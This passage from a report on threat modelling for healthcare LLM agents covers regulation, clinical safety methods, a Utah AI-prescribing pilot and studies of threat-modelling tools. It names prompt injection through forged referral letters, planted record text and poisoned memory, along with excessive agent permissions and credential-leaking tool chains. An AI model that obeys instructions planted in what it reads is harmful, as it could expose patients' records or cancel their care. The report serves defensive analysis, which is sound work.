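
The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to check it. Some systems that are not devices are also high-risk, such as those that triage patients for emergency care. Providers of high-risk systems must manage foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, throughout the system's life. They must also protect the system against attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to make the model fail. Prompt injection fits the Act's general duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs, though the Act doesn't list it as an example.

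These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set start dates of August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2027 for those covered by product laws such as the MDR. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The Commission has also proposed revising the MDR itself, so a supplier should check the latest text of both laws before planning around them.

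The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it matters more to the clinic. An organisation must assess the impact on data protection before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The law lists large-scale use of health data as an example, so an assistant that can search 20,000 patients' records would almost certainly need such an assessment. The team can draw much of the material for it from LINDDUN, the privacy checklist.

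### Clinical safety standards in England

The UK has its own device regulations and its own version of the GDPR. In England, two further standards cover health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the software into use. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician trained in risk management), keep a hazard log, and write a safety case that argues, with evidence, that the software is acceptably safe. The organisation must complete this work before going live and update it when the software changes. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so teams should check for a newer version.

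The split between the two standards suits agents. A supplier can assess what its booking assistant does in general, but only the clinic knows that its diary is usually full, that one clerk approves 200 drafts a day and that nobody checks who sent the referral letters. Filing the supplier's safety case is not enough for a clinic to meet DCB0160.

The DCB standards concern harm to patients, so the theft of 20,000 records would count for little in a hazard log if it didn't affect anyone's care. The NHS covers security and data protection separately, through its Data Security and Protection Toolkit and its criteria for buying digital products.

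### Which agents fall outside device law

Medical device law sorts software mainly by its intended use, meaning what the manufacturer says the software is for. In 2016, the US Congress removed several kinds of health software from the definition of a device.

| Agent | Usual position under US device law | What could bring it inside |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Outside, because the statute lists appointment schedules among administrative uses | Advising patients on symptoms or urgency |
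| Note writer | Usually outside if it only records the visit for a clinician to check | Suggesting a diagnosis or treatment from what it hears |
| Decision support for clinicians | Outside if clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice | Analysing scans or signals, or advising patients directly |

Which software counts as a medical device changes over time and varies by country. In January 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance on decision support so that more products giving a single recommendation can avoid device requirements. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance, a note-writing tool that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is probably a medical device, whereas US suppliers commonly sell such tools as ordinary software.

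A clinic still has legal duties when device law doesn't cover its agent. A US clinic needs a HIPAA risk analysis and a contract with the model's supplier. An EU clinic needs a data protection assessment, and an English clinic probably needs a hazard log as well, since a lost appointment can delay care. But when device law doesn't apply, usually nobody outside the clinic checks its analysis until something goes wrong.

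Intended use is a sensible way to sort software by clinical risk, since a wrong diagnosis is usually more dangerous than a wrong appointment time, but it is a poor guide to the attack surface. An app that examines one uploaded photograph of a mole and reports whether it looks cancerous is a medical device, yet someone who subverts it may reach only that photograph. The assistant in the clinic's original design is administrative software, but subverting it can expose every patient's record and the appointment book. A clinic that takes "not a medical device" to mean "low risk" overlooks this exposure, a mistake that a later section discusses.

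### Official guidance on securing agents

Government guidance on AI security fills part of this gap, because it applies whatever the software is for. Under the UK's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers and operators should model threats to their systems, including attacks specific to AI, and repeat the work when they change a setting. ETSI, a European standards body, has since turned the code into a standard. In a guide to agentic AI, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in other countries advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and limit what agents can access. In early 2026, NIST in the US was still collecting comments on how to secure agents.

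A clinic can use these documents in its contracts, for example by asking a supplier to follow the UK code and share its threat model, including its assumptions about how customers will set up the agent. This is more informative than a statement that the product "complies with HIPAA", because compliance depends partly on how the clinic uses the product.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) looks for ways a process can cause harm even without an attacker. It began in the US military in the 1940s, and hospitals now use it for work such as giving medication. A team divides a process into steps and asks how each one could fail, why, and what would follow. In the common version, the team then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three ratings. The ratings below are illustrative.

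| Step | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the date a patient asks for | The assistant takes 03/04 as 3 April when the patient means 4 March | 5 | 4 | 6 | 120 |
| Sort incoming messages | A message about chest pain waits in the queue | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |

The detection rating is useful for agents because it makes the team ask whether anyone would notice a mistake in time. Writing the month as a word in every confirmation lets patients catch the date error themselves. If that lowers the error's detection rating from 6 to 2, the product falls from 120 to 40.

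The multiplication has the same weakness here as it does for security threats, since it ranks a mistaken date above a possible heart attack, so teams commonly act on the most severe failures whatever their total. Before the assistant reads a message, the clinic could have ordinary software check it for words such as "chest pain" and, if it finds any, alert a nurse and show the patient an emergency number. Patients describe emergencies in many other ways, so the portal should also tell them not to use it for urgent problems.

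FMEA works best when something breaks or someone makes a mistake. It can miss harm that arises when every part works as intended.

### One unsafe action, worked through STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed the theory behind it, and the 2018 *STPA Handbook*, which she wrote with John Thomas, sets out the method's four steps.

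The loss here is serious harm to a patient because of delayed care. The hazard is that a patient has no appointment within the time their treatment allows. The safety constraint is therefore that the assistant must not move an appointment beyond the latest safe date.

Drawing the control structure shows who controls what and what information they get back. At the clinic, a doctor decides when a patient must return, a clerk supervises the assistant, and the assistant controls the appointment book through the booking tool. The assistant receives the free slots and the patient's messages, but the doctor receives no information about changes to the booking.

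To find **unsafe control actions**, the team checks the assistant's power to book and move appointments for each of the four ways an action can be unsafe.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it | The assistant leaves a request for an urgent follow-up unbooked |
| The controller takes it | The assistant moves a blood test beyond the latest safe date |
| The timing or order is wrong | The assistant gives up the old slot before securing a new one |
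| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The assistant books two of six treatment sessions and then stops |

**The team needs to explain how each harm could happen.** For example, a patient has just started methotrexate, a drug that can damage the liver and bone marrow, and needs a blood test within two weeks. The patient writes that they will be away and asks for a later appointment. The assistant books the next free slot after the trip, which is five weeks off. The test will be late even though every security limit has worked. The assistant opened only the right patient's record, changed only that patient's appointment and did what the patient asked.

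The team looks for reasons why the assistant might consider the move acceptable, and why nobody would stop it:

- The appointment book describes the visit only as a "follow-up", so the test looks routine.
- The deadline is in a doctor's note that the assistant didn't retrieve.
- The booking needs no approval, and nobody tells the doctor about the change.
- A forged letter states that the consultant has agreed to the delay.

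The last explanation involves an attacker, but the same control failed. The clinic could therefore add a "no later than" date to each appointment, which only a doctor can set. If a request would move the appointment past that date, or if the date is missing, the booking software would refuse it and send it to the clerk, who would ask the doctor. This would protect the patient from both a misunderstanding and a forged letter, because neither can change the date.

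The control requires doctors to fill in another field. If they often leave it blank, the clerk will get many requests and may start approving them without checking them properly. The clinic should therefore count the blank fields during a trial before it relies on the new rule.

### The hazard log

The team enters the result in the hazard log, which is the running record that both English standards require. A typical entry would look like this:

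| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient has no appointment within the time their treatment allows |
| Possible harm | Undetected damage to the liver or bone marrow |
| Causes | Vague booking entry, unread note, no notice to the doctor, forged letter |
| Existing control | The patient receives a confirmation |
| New controls | "No later than" date enforced by the booking software; notice to the doctor |
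| Evidence | Tests with invented patients, including blank dates and a false letter |
| Remaining risk | The doctor enters the wrong date |
| Owner | Clinical safety officer |

The hazard log entry starts from the harm to the patient, while each row of the clinic's threat table starts from something that could go wrong in the system. One hazard can therefore have causes from several threats. Staff keep the log open after launch and add near misses to it, such as a patient ringing to ask why a blood test has moved.

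### Where safety and security teams should share findings

The booking entry in the methotrexate example was vague because of a security fix, which used neutral phrases to keep diagnoses out of confirmation emails. Before the change, a doctor might have written "methotrexate bloods, by 14 March", and the assistant would have seen the deadline. Each decision was reasonable on its own, but together they removed the assistant's only warning.

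The EU's device cybersecurity guidance warns that security can harm patients by being too restrictive as well as too weak. The FDA wants manufacturers to manage security and safety risks in separate processes, because the two assess risk differently, but to pass findings between them. This is sensible for a clinic too, because scoring every risk on one list would make data theft look trivial beside clinical harm, or mean inventing a probability for a forged letter.

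At the clinic, the two groups should share findings in four situations:

- When they draw the system, they should start from the same diagram and the same list of unacceptable outcomes.
- When a hazard could result from false information, the clinical safety officer should pass it to whoever runs the threat model, who asks whether a stranger could supply that information.
- When a threat could change a patient's care, it should go into the hazard log.
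- When either group changes what the assistant can see or do, the other should review the change before it goes live.

At a small clinic, this may take two people and a half-hour meeting. The last situation is the easiest to overlook, because a security fix looks finished once it has removed the threat.

### Utah's staged review of an AI prescriber

Another way to control an agent's first months is to withdraw human review in stages, as Utah has tried. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which its app prescribes acne treatment without a doctor writing the prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how patients scan their faces and answer health questions, and the app then chooses from eight creams and gels. The app may not treat children, pregnant patients or severe acne. Utah set aside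 its rule that only a licensed professional may prescribe.

The stages depend on results as well as the number of patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the conditions, and HealthDay reports the patient numbers.

| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two Utah-licensed physicians approve every prescription before it goes out |
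| 2 | Next 400 | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the app has sent them |
| 3 | All later patients | Physicians review at least 10% each month |

To leave the first stage, the app must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss none of the "hard stops" that should exclude a patient. Nolla must report a severe adverse event, a critical failure or a data breach within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to full physician review. This is better than a fixed timetable because poor results stop the company from advancing.

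The conditions still give limited assurance about rare failures. If 20 of the first 500 patients should be excluded and the app catches all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. In the third stage, if physicians review only the minimum sample, a wrong prescription has about a one in ten chance of being reviewed. The short list of mild drugs probably protects patients more than the sampling does, because it limits the harm from any mistake.

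Utah learned some of this from an earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. At first, the company could send renewals without prior review once physicians had checked 250 in total. The state changed this to 250 for each group of drugs, so that a good record on common medicines would not count towards riskier ones. The state also removed two drugs from the list. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. Nolla met the board before approval, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews.

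Staged review measures how the app does with ordinary patients. It is much less likely to catch deliberate deception, because a physician who sees the same altered photographs and false answers may well agree with the app's decision. Even a long record of correct acne prescriptions would not show whether an outsider could get at the stored photographs and medical histories.

Utah's procedure includes some security work. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants give the state a demonstration or test version of the product, which officials can "red-team" (try to make fail). Companies whose products use generative AI also submit the cases from their own red-teaming, and outside auditors stress-test the guardrails of pilots already running. The procedure doesn't explicitly require a threat model, and the red-teaming comes at the sixth of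 eight steps, when the product already exists. The questions for a first application, in *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, cover benefits, vulnerable patients, monitoring and how to reverse a stage, but not attackers.

The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) requires "general cybersecurity best practices", including separate systems for testing and live use and checks on the integrity of software and data. Its cybersecurity clause mentions neither threat modelling nor adversarial testing. Some of the clinical safeguards also help with security. Patients must prove their identity and photograph the medicine's label, and the company then checks the prescription against a national prescription network, which should catch some forged labels. In March 2026, two months after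 Utah announced the pilot, MedCity News (2026) reported that the security firm Mindgard had found flaws in a Doctronic chatbot.

Utah could close much of the gap by asking applicants, in the first proposal, what the agent reads, what it can do and whose data it can reach. The answers would fit on a page, and officials could use them to decide where to focus the red-teaming. Utah Code's *Participation in Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory* (2024) also lets the office add cybersecurity audits for technologies it considers higher risk. An app that holds thousands of patients' facial images and medical histories would be a reasonable candidate, even if the treatments involved are only mild creams.

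## How well do these methods find the threats that matter?

The clinic's team uses its threat table for both the HIPAA risk analysis and the hazard log, so a threat missing from the table will probably be missing from those too. In the most detailed study of how much such tables leave out, which predates LLM agents, student teams using STRIDE reported mostly real threats but missed about two thirds of those they could have found. Researchers have since compared methods on one company's LLM system and tested several tools that draft threat models, but they have not measured whether these methods or tools prevent harm.

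### What student teams found with STRIDE

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the main part of the study, 41 of them worked in ten teams on a system for publishing digital newspapers. Each team drew a data flow diagram, went through Microsoft's catalogue of threats and reported what it found. Two of the researchers then compared the reports with the threats in the catalogue that applied to the system.

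The average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 wrong ones, and overlooked 38.7. On average, 81% of a team's reported threats were correct, but the team found only 36% of the threats it was looking for. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per person-hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. At 1.8 per person-hour, finding the clinic's 15 threats would take about eight person-hours, so two minutes per STRIDE question looks optimistic.

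In a third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system that already had login and permission controls. Their results were slightly worse, with 76% of the reported threats correct and 31% of all threats found.

Individual teams varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The best team also reported 15 wrong threats, the most of any team, so a group that wants a complete list may have to accept some wrong entries. The students didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search as more difficult tended to find more, so a team that finds the exercise easy may have missed threats.

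The study counted every threat equally, so the two thirds that were missed could be more or less than two thirds of the danger. Denial of service had the most overlooked threats, and many of those may have been minor. But the study counted a threat as missed only if it was in Microsoft's catalogue, which predates LLMs, so a team could have found everything in it and still known nothing about prompt injection. The results also come from students working on one system, and experienced analysts might do better.

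### Vague threats and the value of diagrams

The choice between versions of STRIDE seems to matter little. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared analysing a diagram element by element with analysing it interaction by interaction, and found no significant difference in the number of threats found per hour or in the share that were correct.

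How carefully a team describes each threat matters more than how many threats it lists. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, compared a team using ordinary STRIDE with a team using eSTRIDE, a variant that aims for a shorter list. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. The assessors judged none of the threats wrong, but 15 of the STRIDE team's were too vague to assess. For example, that team had agreed that someone could hack a user's phone without discussing how. Without the vague entries, its list had 12 threats, one fewer than the eSTRIDE team's.

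Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti suggest in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* that a useful description identifies the design flaw, proposes a remedy, explains why the threat matters and fits the particular system. A description that said only "prompt injection through letters" would do none of these. The clinic's format of precondition, execution and impact requires the team to supply most of this information.

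Data flow diagrams may help less than their popularity suggests, at least when people check a finished list of threats. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students in two countries a list of real and fabricated threats. Among students who had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts of a system, also having a data flow diagram made no significant difference to how well they told real threats from fabricated ones. Students who had both still considered the data flow diagram more useful than the sequence diagram.

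A follow-up experiment also tested advice from an LLM. *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment; A Deep Dive* (Mbaka, 2025) reports that participants did no better with a diagram or LLM advice than with neither, and no better with both than with one. They considered some of the written material, such as the threat descriptions, more useful.

These experiments tested how well students judged threats that someone else had written, not how well they found new ones. They suggest that an outside reviewer needs well-written threats more than another diagram, but they don't show that the clinic should stop drawing diagrams. The clinic's team found the unapproved confirmation email by following its data flows.

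### Three methods on one company's email system

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested threat-modelling methods designed for AI on a real company's system. The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports for them, partly with LLM agents. Like the clinic message assistant, it handles text from outsiders and private data, and sends out the results.

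The researchers searched the academic literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 papers down to eight and chose three methods:

- **AI-as-a-Service framework:** lists STRIDE threats for each group of assets, such as data and models.
- **ADMIn:** looks for attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- **ThreatFinderAI:** a software tool that adds prompts, models and other AI parts to the diagram and draws threats from public catalogues.

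The company's diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The researchers applied each method to the four processes that used generative AI and to the flows into and out of them. They then checked which categories in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications each method had found.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
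| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
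| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |

Of the nine categories that applied, the AI-as-a-Service framework found three and the other two methods found four each. All three missed the remaining five. Excessive agency means giving an LLM more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. Improper output handling means passing a model's output to people or other software without checking it.

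### Why these gaps matter for an agent

Failing to identify prompt injection is the most serious gap for an agent because an attacker who injects an instruction can use every tool the agent has. An attack that may only spoil a report in a report-writing system could cancel appointments or send out test results at the clinic. A team using the AI-as-a-Service framework might ask only whether someone could alter a referral letter, not what the letter could make the assistant do. Four of the clinic's 15 threats depend on planted text: hidden instructions in a letter, planted text in another patient's record, the poisoned memory and the mass cancellation. A team that doesn't know text can carry commands also has less reason to question the assistant's permissions.

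Excessive agency is nearly as important, and all three methods missed it. Eight of the clinic's threats arise because the assistant's account or booking tool can do more than it needs to. A team that found prompt injection but not excessive agency might buy a filter for hostile text, which will sometimes fail, and leave the account able to open 20,000 records. Supply chain threats also matter because the clinic rents its model and buys its EHR, but the team can do less about them at the design stage.

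The comparison may be slightly unfair to the AI-as-a-Service framework, which covers "evasion". In evasion, an attacker manipulates input to change a model's behaviour, and prompt injection is closely related. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues assigned a threat to an OWASP category only when the match was clear. Still, a team that has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to think of it from the word "evasion".

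### What the company's developers thought

Seven of the company's developers rated the methods on seven aspects, including the effort of regular use. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues report that ThreatFinderAI had the highest average rating on all seven. The developers named prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable findings. Although the system mainly reads emails from strangers, one developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". All three methods got their lowest ratings for threats that involve people's behaviour, such as trusting a model's output too readily. To use any of the methods regularly, the developers wanted templates, brief training and a link to the tickets they already use to track work.

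The developers had not tried the methods themselves. Before giving their ratings, they read a report on the results that included the comparison with OWASP's list, so they knew which method had covered the most.

The coverage results also come from one system, and the researchers themselves decided which category each threat belonged to. Nobody attacked the system to test whether the threats were real or whether the five missed categories contained a serious flaw. All three methods date from 2024, so the results don't cover MAESTRO or OWASP's guide to agents. A method with "AI" in its name may still omit permissions, which gives a clinic good reason to check any method it adopts for that gap. ADMIn found one more category than the AI-as-a-Service framework, but that isn't enough to show that it is generally better.

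### Tools that draft threat models

ThreMoLIA (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) uses an LLM to write threat models for applications that contain LLMs. It retrieves threat frameworks and project documents, gives them to the model with a description of the system, and checks the result. The researchers tried the idea on a simple application with ChatGPT-3.5. The model's reply consisted of questions about which framework to use and whether to cover the whole system. They found the trial encouraging but reported no scores, and noted that there was no agreed benchmark for the quality of a threat model.

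The ThreMoLIA team later tested its tool on software with known flaws. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) compares ThreMoLIA, now running on GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE to a diagram. The test applications, both deliberately insecure for training and testing, were AzureGoat, a cloud system with 7 known flaws, and VulnBank, a banking application with 63. The tools received diagrams and descriptions but not the lists of flaws. For each flaw, an expert judged whether any of the threats the tools listed described it.

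| Application | Microsoft's tool | ThreMoLIA, diagram only | ThreMoLIA, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| VulnBank | 35 of 63 | 46 of 63 | 58 of 63 |

Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in VulnBank's AI customer support, while ThreMoLIA's best result included all ten. This is strong evidence against relying on an ordinary STRIDE tool for an LLM application. The size of ThreMoLIA's lead is less certain, because its best score combined the results of two sets of prompts, whereas Microsoft's tool ran once.

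The test also didn't measure how many threats ThreMoLIA hallucinated. The tool automatically removes threats that its own check identifies as hallucinations, and Adamov and colleagues don't report how many it removed. They counted the remaining threats as valid even if they matched no known flaw, because a design can have threats that never become flaws. This is reasonable, but a tool could raise its score by producing a longer list, which would take a clinic more hours to read.

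The two sets of prompts also show that similar runs miss some of the same flaws. One covered 54 of VulnBank's 63 flaws and the other covered 52, with 48 in common, so together they covered 58 and missed five. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples. That method would give too low a total here, 54 × 52 ÷ 48 or about 58.5, and wrongly suggest that the two runs had found almost every flaw. The clinic would learn more by comparing the tool's list with one from a clerk or a nurse than by running the tool again.

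Comparisons with human experts are less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts on two systems that used biometric login. The tools performed poorly overall and were worst at finding the threats that experts had found. The prompts mattered about as much as the model. The researchers matched the tools' threats to the human ones with software that compares the meaning of sentences, which can fail to recognise that two different descriptions refer to the same threat.

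*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models produced plausible threats, including some that weren't on the reference lists, but with less depth and reliability than experts. It is hard to measure how often models invent threats, because a threat missing from the experts' list may be a hallucination or one the experts overlooked. All the models in these tests now have successors, so current tools may well do better.

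### A tool that invents connections

ThreatForest, from Amazon Web Services, produces attack trees from a program's source code. It links each attack step to a technique in a catalogue such as MITRE's ATT&CK and proposes protections. In *ThreatForest*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on seven sample applications, including one for healthcare analytics. It produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application.

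A panel of LLMs graded ThreatForest's results, with some review by human experts. The threats, trees and protections scored between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1, but the panel considered only 29% of the links from steps to catalogued techniques defensible. This weakness appeared in all seven applications and was caused by the component that matched steps to techniques by the similarity of their wording. When the same LLM was given a single request, without ThreatForest's separate stages, the share of defensible links rose to 63%.

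A wrong link can waste a security team's time, since the catalogue's advice will concern a different attack. The link also looks more authoritative than a vague threat because it has an official identifier. The scores cover what ThreatForest wrote, so they don't measure how many real flaws it missed. Leo and colleagues say experts must review its output before anyone uses it in production, and the tool pauses at three points for corrections.

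### Checking an agent's code

ACaM, released in November 2026 by researchers at Pennsylvania State University and IBM, works out what an agent can do by analysing the code of its tools rather than their descriptions, which may be wrong. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found mismatches between description and code in 10% to 13% of cases. Its example is a weather tool that also reads a credentials file and sends it out. The agent's LLM can't detect this because it receives only the description.

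ACaM first uses fixed rules to trace how data moves through the code. An LLM then answers narrow questions about what parts of the code mean, but it can't overrule anything the rules have established. ACaM also follows data from one tool to another. In one example, two tools look harmless on their own, but the first, a news tool, saves its access token in shared memory, and the second, a tool for saving preferences, sends everything in that memory to a different service.

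Santra and colleagues tested ACaM on 43 real agents, including nine multi-agent systems. When they planted chains of this kind in agents, ACaM scored 0.980 out of 1 for reconstructing them, compared with 0.903 for the best LLM-only method. In the unmodified agents, it found 123 paths that could run an attacker's code or expose credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all of them existed in the code. They also built working exploits for ten of the serious findings. A separate AI agent confirmed about 1,800 further paths of medium to high impact.

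The exploits are the best evidence so far that a tool can find real weaknesses in agents before release. Most of the paths are only possible weaknesses, because a path in the code doesn't show that an attacker could reach it. ACaM works on Python source code and can't analyse the inside of remote services or deliberately disguised code. It labels what it can't resolve "unknown" rather than safe.

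The code check also needs finished tools, so it can't replace design-stage work. At the clinic, it might show that the assistant can copy test results into a booking. It probably wouldn't show that the appointment system then emails those results to the patient, because that happens in a supplier's software. The team had already found that step on its diagram. The clinic could use the diagram during design, then ask its supplier to run a code check once the tools exist.

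### What would count as success?

Three measures of success are more useful than the number of plausible threats a method lists: whether later tests or incidents confirm the threats, whether the team changes the design in response, and whether patients and their data come to less harm. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) warns against confusing the range of threats people have identified with the range researchers have tested on working agents.

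For a few agents, researchers have tested whether predicted attacks work. The ACaM exploits are one example. In another, Zambare and colleagues used MAESTRO to predict ten attacks on their network monitor and carried out two of them. In both cases, the researchers chose which findings to confirm. A stronger test would be to give independent attackers an agent's threat model, let them try anything, and count the successful attacks that it did not list. The threat model could be checked against real incidents in the same way, provided it was dated before they happened. Nobody appears to have published either check for a healthcare agent.

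There is only thin evidence that threat modelling changes designs. In the third year of their study, Scandariato and colleagues compared the security requirements that four student teams wrote before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, every team had assumed that some kind of login existed. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. However, the teams had also spent more time thinking about the system by then, and there was no comparison group working without STRIDE.

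The closest equivalent in healthcare is Kearns's redesign of an agent that writes hospital reports. Kearns measured how well the new design resisted attacks, but did not test whether a developer who had skipped the threat model would have made the same changes. Nagaraja and Bahsi showed that STRIDE can be used in healthcare by applying it to a health assistant. They did not compare the threats they found with known flaws or with another team's list, so we can't tell from their work how much STRIDE misses.

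None of these studies measured how much harm threat modelling prevented. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much controls such as restricted network access reduce the risk from an OpenClaw agent, but it uses attack trees rather than counts of incidents before and after the controls were added. Serious incidents are probably too rare for a small study to show whether threat modelling prevents them. Suppose 1% of clinics have a serious agent incident each year and threat modelling halves that rate. A study would need to follow about 4,700 clinics that used it and 4,700 that didn't for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

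A single clinic can run a more modest test by saving a dated copy of its threat list, asking someone who hasn't seen the list to attack the prototype using invented patients, and counting the successful attacks that aren't on the list. If the tester gets the assistant to reveal a patient's address by a route nobody listed, the team knows that its method missed a threat and that the assistant has a flaw. The team should look for other threats of the same kind before fixing that one.

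## Why do teams skip threat modelling when a use case looks low risk?

Nobody appears to have asked teams that build LLM agents why they skip threat modelling. The best explanation comes from interviews with other software teams and from surveys that security companies paid for. Most of the people interviewed already cared about security, so their answers are better evidence of why supporters of threat modelling skip it for some systems than of why sceptics never start.

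### How organisations choose what to analyse

*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 13 security specialists at seven large organisations, in sectors such as finance, energy and transport. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored the study and supplied the contacts. All seven organisations did some threat modelling. Most had introduced it only about five years earlier, according to *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023), a longer report on the same interviews.

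Some of the organisations required a threat model for applications that were sensitive or important to the business. For other applications, the developers decided whether to ask for one. The interviewees mostly didn't want threat modelling to be compulsory, because they expected teams would then treat it as box-ticking. Under this arrangement, a system may not be analysed if nobody has rated it as high risk and its developers aren't worried about it, which could easily be true of an assistant that books appointments.

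Even high-risk systems had to wait, because the security teams were working through a backlog of applications already in use and had less time for new designs. Documentation was often out of date, so participants might begin a session by working out what the system looked like. Teams that started very early struggled to define the scope, and teams that started late sometimes found flaws they could no longer fix.

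### What the clinic's label leaves out

The clinic's team calls its message assistant low risk because it "gives no medical advice". That phrase describes the assistant's purpose, but the damage it could do depends on what it can access, which in the original design is every record and every booking.

| Question | Answer based on purpose | Answer based on reach |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data could leak? | The patient who wrote the message | All 20,000 patients |
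| What could change? | The appointment the patient asked about | Any appointment in the book |
| Who can influence it? | The patient it is helping | Anyone whose text it reads, including strangers who forge referral letters |
| What does a failure look like? | An unhelpful reply, which the clerk corrects | Stolen records or a day of cancelled appointments |

None of the 15 threats on the clinic's original list requires the assistant to give medical advice. The assistant's intended purpose doesn't matter to someone who wants patients' records. The label doesn't rule out clinical harm either, since the assistant could postpone a blood test that a patient needs urgently. It also depends on the model obeying its instructions, because nothing else in the original design stops the assistant from drafting medical advice.

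The same gap between purpose and reach contributed to the leak through a note-taking agent at the Ontario hospital. The agent could reach everyone on an old invitation, even though taking notes sounds harmless. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, it joined a meeting through the calendar of a physician who had left the hospital 15 months earlier.

Teams understandably judge risk by an assistant's purpose because they know the purpose first. A practice manager can describe an appointment assistant months before anyone requests an EHR account for it. Many organisations use risk tiering, which means sorting projects by risk at intake to decide how much security review each one gets. At that point, the purpose may be the only thing on the form. Later, someone gives the assistant access to every record because a narrower account would take more work, and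 nobody updates the rating. The mistake is hard to notice because a team that skips the threat model never writes the list of permissions that would reveal it.

Specialists also let a device's purpose guide which threats they focus on. *There are rabbit holes I want to go down* (Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 12 security experts who work for or with medical device manufacturers each reviewed two of three invented devices: an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer. One expert gave less weight to the robot's data-analysis servers because a failure there might affect patient data but would not endanger the patient during surgery. Only two experts explicitly raised the possibility of harm to many patients at once, although the FDA asks manufacturers to consider it.

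Putting physical safety first makes sense for a surgical robot, but the same habit would mislead someone reviewing the clinic's assistant, whose most serious threats involve the kind of data server the expert set aside. The study was small and used fictional devices, so it can't show how common the habit is. Gifts from Cisco and MedCrypt, which offers threat-modelling training for medical devices, supported the work.

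### Reading a low legal class as low risk

Device law can reinforce the low-risk label. Thompson and colleagues' sequencer would be in class A, the lowest risk class under the EU's rules for diagnostic equipment, even though earlier research had found many ways to attack such machines. The class depends mainly on which tests a laboratory runs and how dangerous a wrong result would be, not on how easily someone could break into the machine.

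Nobody seems to have measured how often teams mistake a low device class for low risk. Teams are probably even more tempted to assume low risk when device law doesn't cover the software at all, as with the clinic's assistant. A manager who hears from a lawyer that the assistant is "not a medical device" may conclude that it is low risk in general, when the lawyer was only addressing whether it legally counts as a device.

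### Trust in somebody else's safeguards

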